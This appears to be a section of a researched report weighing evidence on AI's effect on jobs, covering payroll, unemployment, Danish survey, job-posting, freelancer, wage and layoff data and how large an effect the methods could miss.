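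Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by nine points after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, or demand for graduates weakened for some other reason, the smaller figure is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI may be hurting graduates because it is good at what universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of that effect. Among occupations with few graduates, young people also did worse in the more exposed ones, so education can't be the whole explanation.

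A further objection is that ADP's clients may not be typical. In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers widened by only about two percentage points between 2022 and 2024, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. Almost all of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional services, information and finance, where much white-collar work is done, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey, although the survey figure has a wide margin of error.

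Remote work is another plausible explanation for weak junior hiring, because firms may prefer not to train beginners they rarely see. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. In the ADP data, the same adjustment reduced the 18-point gap only to 15 points. The two studies used different records, and neither establishes whether remote work explains the link.

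Brynjolfsson and colleagues rightly describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. It is well established that young people's prospects in office jobs exposed to AI have worsened, but a substantial part of the 19% could have other causes.

### Unemployment and the mix of occupations

In a March 2026 study, Anthropic's economists compared unemployment among the quarter of workers most exposed to AI with unemployment among the 30% who had no measurable exposure. They used the monthly government survey that produces the unemployment rate, in which unemployed people report their previous occupation. Unemployment had risen very slightly more in the most exposed group since ChatGPT's release, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

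The study did find a sign of weaker hiring. People aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. Older workers had no such decline. This supports the ADP findings with independent data, but some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university.

McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, updated the analysis in July 2026 and still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory also noted that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people and that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs had softened over the previous year. He said the damage was not wider because Claude did not handle all the tasks of any occupation in the O*NET database, which means people were not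 yet using it as a drop-in worker in any of them.

Unemployment is a poor measure of displacement, though a good one of hardship. It doesn't count a programmer who takes a job in a shop or a freelancer who has lost half their clients. New graduates who have never worked have no previous occupation to report, so comparisons of unemployment by occupation leave them out even if they are looking for work.

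The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. If clerks fall from 10% of workers to 8% and nurses rise from 5% to 7%, the mix has changed by two percentage points. In October 2025 Martha Gimbel and colleagues reported that the mix had changed only about one percentage point more since ChatGPT's release than it had over a similar period when the internet was spreading. Some of the change began before ChatGPT's release.

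This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but the index barely changes when losses are confined to one occupation. If every accounts clerk in the country lost their job to AI and found work elsewhere, it would move by about one point. It also doesn't change when a firm replaces juniors with seniors in the same occupation.

### The evidence from Denmark

Danish data allow a more direct test because researchers can link people's answers about AI to their pay and working hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, covering 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, customer support and software development. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't.

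They found no effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Savings that small were unlikely to lead to many job losses.

The Danish result is the most precise of these findings and a strong reason to doubt that chatbots alone displaced many existing employees by 2024. It is compatible with the findings on young Americans, because a study of people in work can easily miss people firms never hired. The study also covers chatbots, and agents that can carry out long tasks arrived later.

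### Job postings and the rise of agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, tried to separate the effect of agents from that of other AI. They used records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They counted a response as agentic if it ended with the model calling a software tool, such as to run code or edit a file. Agentic responses rose from 8.5% of OpenRouter use in September 2025 to 77% a year later.

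Few companies disclose how much they use agents, so Borri and colleagues inferred each company's exposure from its share price. For every company they estimated the equation

weekly return = α + β × growth in agent use + γ × market return + error

over 26 weeks. A company has a high β, which they call its "agentic beta", if its shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use grows quickly. A high score therefore suggests that investors expect the company to gain from agents. As a check, Borri and colleagues searched later company reports and found that high-scoring companies were more likely to mention AI agents.

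They then matched the scores to 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed US companies. On 29 September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work on its own for longer than earlier versions. Borri and colleagues held each company's score at its level just before the release and compared its advertisements over the following months with those from July to September.

Over the next six months, a company scoring one standard deviation above average (higher than about five in six companies) posted 4.73% fewer jobs than an otherwise similar company with an average score. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 7.8%. High- and low-scoring companies did not differ significantly in any month before the release, which supports the comparison. Exposure to AI use in general made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for agents.

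The decline was concentrated in junior and mid-level jobs. The table gives the six-month estimates after adjusting for general AI exposure, which lowers the overall figure to 4.2%.

| Type of job | Change in postings | Change in other postings |
|---|---|---|
| Senior title | −0.4% (not significant) | −4.5% |
| At least six years' experience required | +1.5% (not significant) | −4.9% |
| Applicants expected to use AI tools | −0.2% (not significant) | −5.2% |
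| Remote or hybrid | −1.7% (not significant) | −4.5% |

The first two rows fit the ADP findings, because in both cases firms cut back on beginners and kept recruiting experienced people. In the last row, advertisements for remote jobs seem to have fallen less than those for on-site jobs, though they should have fallen most if agents were replacing remote workers. The difference isn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that remote jobs were safer.

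Other details fit poorly with agents taking over office work. Technology and telecoms companies, which were among the first to use coding agents, had almost no decline in job advertisements. Healthcare companies had the largest, at 6.7%. Advertisements for production and transport jobs fell about as much as those for managers and professionals. The usual measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI did not predict which companies posted fewer jobs.

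Share prices may reflect news about US tariffs as well as agents. The 26 weeks before the release began around the start of April 2025, when tariff news made share prices plunge and then recover. Agent use on OpenRouter happened to more than double between April and May and then fall by almost half in June. Some companies may have high scores because their shares recovered from the tariff news in those same weeks, and tariffs could also have slowed their hiring later.

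Borri and colleagues' other test is less vulnerable to this problem because it recalculates the scores every month. Its estimates are smaller, at 2.1% fewer postings over six months and 3.2% fewer over nine, but they are safer to rely on. Agents probably reduced recruitment at some companies, but the evidence that they did so by doing the work of junior office staff is still indirect.

### Do fewer postings mean fewer jobs?

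Companies advertise jobs to replace people who leave as well as to grow, so a fall in postings can mean a much smaller fall in employment. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 150 of them leave each year, and it advertises for 150 replacements. If it cuts its advertisements by 4.73% and still hires one person for each, it hires about seven fewer people and ends the year with about 993 employees, 0.7% fewer than it started with.

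The number of jobs might not fall. Fewer people have been leaving their jobs since 2022, so companies need fewer replacements. If seven fewer people left the company in the example, it would still have 1,000 employees. Companies may also fill posts internally, use one advertisement for several openings, or leave up advertisements for jobs they don't intend to fill soon.

Borri and colleagues compared job postings across companies, not employment. Even if exposed companies shrank, workers might have found jobs at others. Menaka Hampole and colleagues studied an earlier period and found that AI reduced demand for the tasks it could do, but that companies using it grew and workers shifted to other tasks, which offset much of the effect on employment.

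A lasting fall in job postings still matters to people looking for a first job, because they depend entirely on vacancies. It is therefore a better early warning than layoffs, particularly if employers replace people with AI mainly by leaving jobs unfilled.

### Freelancers

Online freelancing is the closest thing to a real test of whether AI displaces remote workers. The work is already remote and divided into projects by the client, and a client who prefers AI can stop posting projects without reorganising a department or dismissing anyone.

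Demand for some kinds of freelance work fell quickly after generative AI tools were released. A 2025 paper by Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, job posts for writing and coding on a large freelancing platform had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that AI could not easily do. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators became widely available. An earlier study of Upwork by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found smaller effects on individual freelancers. In the affected occupations, their monthly jobs fell by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%, and having a good record did not protect them.

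Some freelancers gained work. In another 2025 study, Ole Teutloff and colleagues divided freelance work into 116 kinds. Demand for writing, translation and other work that a chatbot could do fell 20% to 50% below its expected level, with the sharpest drop in projects lasting one to three weeks. Demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled. Translators can't easily switch to building chatbots, so the gains probably went mostly to other people.

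Ryan Stevens's *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) uses payment records from customers of Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. The firms that spent the most on freelance platforms before ChatGPT had, by late 2025, cut that spending the most and increased their AI spending the most. For each dollar these firms cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. This links AI spending to lost freelance work within the same firms, which studies of whole occupations can't do. It doesn't prove that AI did the same work for 3% of the price, because some firms may have dropped the work or given it to employees.

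Most of this happened before AI could do a typical freelance project from start to finish. In October 2025 the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of the projects, though the index consists largely of design, video and audio work, and the early losses were in writing and coding. A client who gets a usable draft from a chatbot can finish the job without a freelancer, so freelancers have lost work to AI that falls far short of a drop-in worker.

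Freelancers' experience may be a poor guide to how fast employees will lose jobs, because an employee does many kinds of work, knows the firm and costs money to dismiss. It is a better guide to what could happen if replacing an employee with AI became as easy as replacing a freelance copywriter already is.

### Wages

If AI makes workers easier to replace, their pay may suffer before their jobs disappear. Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, found this effect in government data for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if it scored at least 0.5 on Anthropic's measure of observed use. These occupations employed about 5.8 million workers. After 2023, their real wages were about 6.7% lower, relative to other occupations, than the earlier pattern implied. The gap was 10.7% among the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and not statistically significant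 among the highest-paid.

Edlich and Slok describe this as slower wage growth, but they compare wage levels before and after, which implies a single gap of 6.7% rather than a further 6.7% loss each year. Their most striking figure, a 24% gap for service occupations, comes from a small sample, and they advise caution about it.

The timing makes AI an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. Few firms had automated much work with AI in 2023 and 2024. Pay for restaurant, warehouse and other low-paid in-person work had also risen unusually fast after the pandemic, as employers struggled to fill jobs. Low-paid office workers would have fallen behind those workers even without ChatGPT.

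Two other sources found little effect on pay. In the ADP data, base salaries changed similarly in more and less exposed occupations, although employees who stayed at the same firm got slightly smaller real raises in the more exposed ones. These figures omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs. Borri and colleagues found no fall in exposed companies' advertised salaries after the agent release.

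Pay is rising more slowly than prices for reasons that have little to do with exposure to AI. Average hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November 2026, while inflation was about 3.7%, so a clerk whose real pay fell slightly was like most other workers.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, put the total for November at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 20,992 of these cuts (28%) to AI, according to Challenger figures in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

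That is about 13,000 cuts a month. US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so even if every claim were true, AI would account for less than 1% of them. AI also became a much more common explanation for layoffs in a year when, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), total announced cuts were down 41%.

There are good reasons to doubt the count. Blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales or too much hiring, as the case of Block suggests. The monthly figures also vary widely, and November's was more than 16 times October's. AI's abilities didn't change that much in a month, so the count mostly reflects when a few large companies make announcements.

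An announced cut may also be years away or not involve office work. The consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble plans to use automation to cut its supply-chain staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, and many of those people presumably work in factories and warehouses. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) gives a sensible test from Challenger and the data company Lightcast, that an employer's plan should specify the work AI will change.

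The layoff count also leaves out vacancies that employers quietly cancel and freelancers who stop getting work, the two groups for which the evidence of displacement is best. Employers may also avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting their staff. Researchers in California found suggestive evidence in unemployment-insurance claims that layoffs had risen among workers with degrees in jobs exposed to AI, a rise that the ADP records did not show. The count is therefore a guide to how employers explain layoffs, but it is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of jobs lost to AI.

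### How large an effect could these methods miss?

Anthropic estimated that its method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in the unemployment rate of the most exposed quarter of workers, compared with unexposed workers. The most exposed quarter is roughly 40 million people, so AI could have left as many as 400,000 of them unemployed, adding about a quarter of a point to the national rate, without the study detecting it.

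The ADP comparison is also imprecise for experienced workers. Among people aged 35 to 40, the estimated difference between the most and least exposed occupations is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Edlich and Slok found "no detectable employment effects", but their estimate is even less precise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so it is compatible with the loss of a fifth of the jobs in the exposed occupations.

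An effect much larger than these margins would show up in the unemployment data. If AI had put the most exposed tenth of workers out of work, unemployment in the most exposed quarter would have risen from 3% to 43%, and the national rate from 4% to 13%. Anthropic's method would also have detected a white-collar slump on the scale of the 2008 financial crisis, which would have doubled the rate in the most exposed quarter to 6%.

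The data therefore rule out the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, by which unemployment could have reached 10% in May 2026, but not the later dates. They also rule out any claim that half of entry-level white-collar jobs have already gone, since young people's employment in exposed occupations at ADP's clients fell by 11%.

It isn't yet possible to tell from unemployment data which of Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030 is most accurate. The scenarios begin in mid-2026. If unemployment were rising in a straight line towards the 11.9% of the extreme scenario, it would have risen by about one percentage point between June and November, but it fell by 0.2 points. However, AI's reach and use rise along curves in that scenario, so most of the increase in unemployment could come later.

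The data also lag behind the technology. The Danish surveys ended in 2024, and the ADP records stop in June 2026, the month in which Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If employers have begun to replace people with that model or its successors, almost none of these studies could have detected it.
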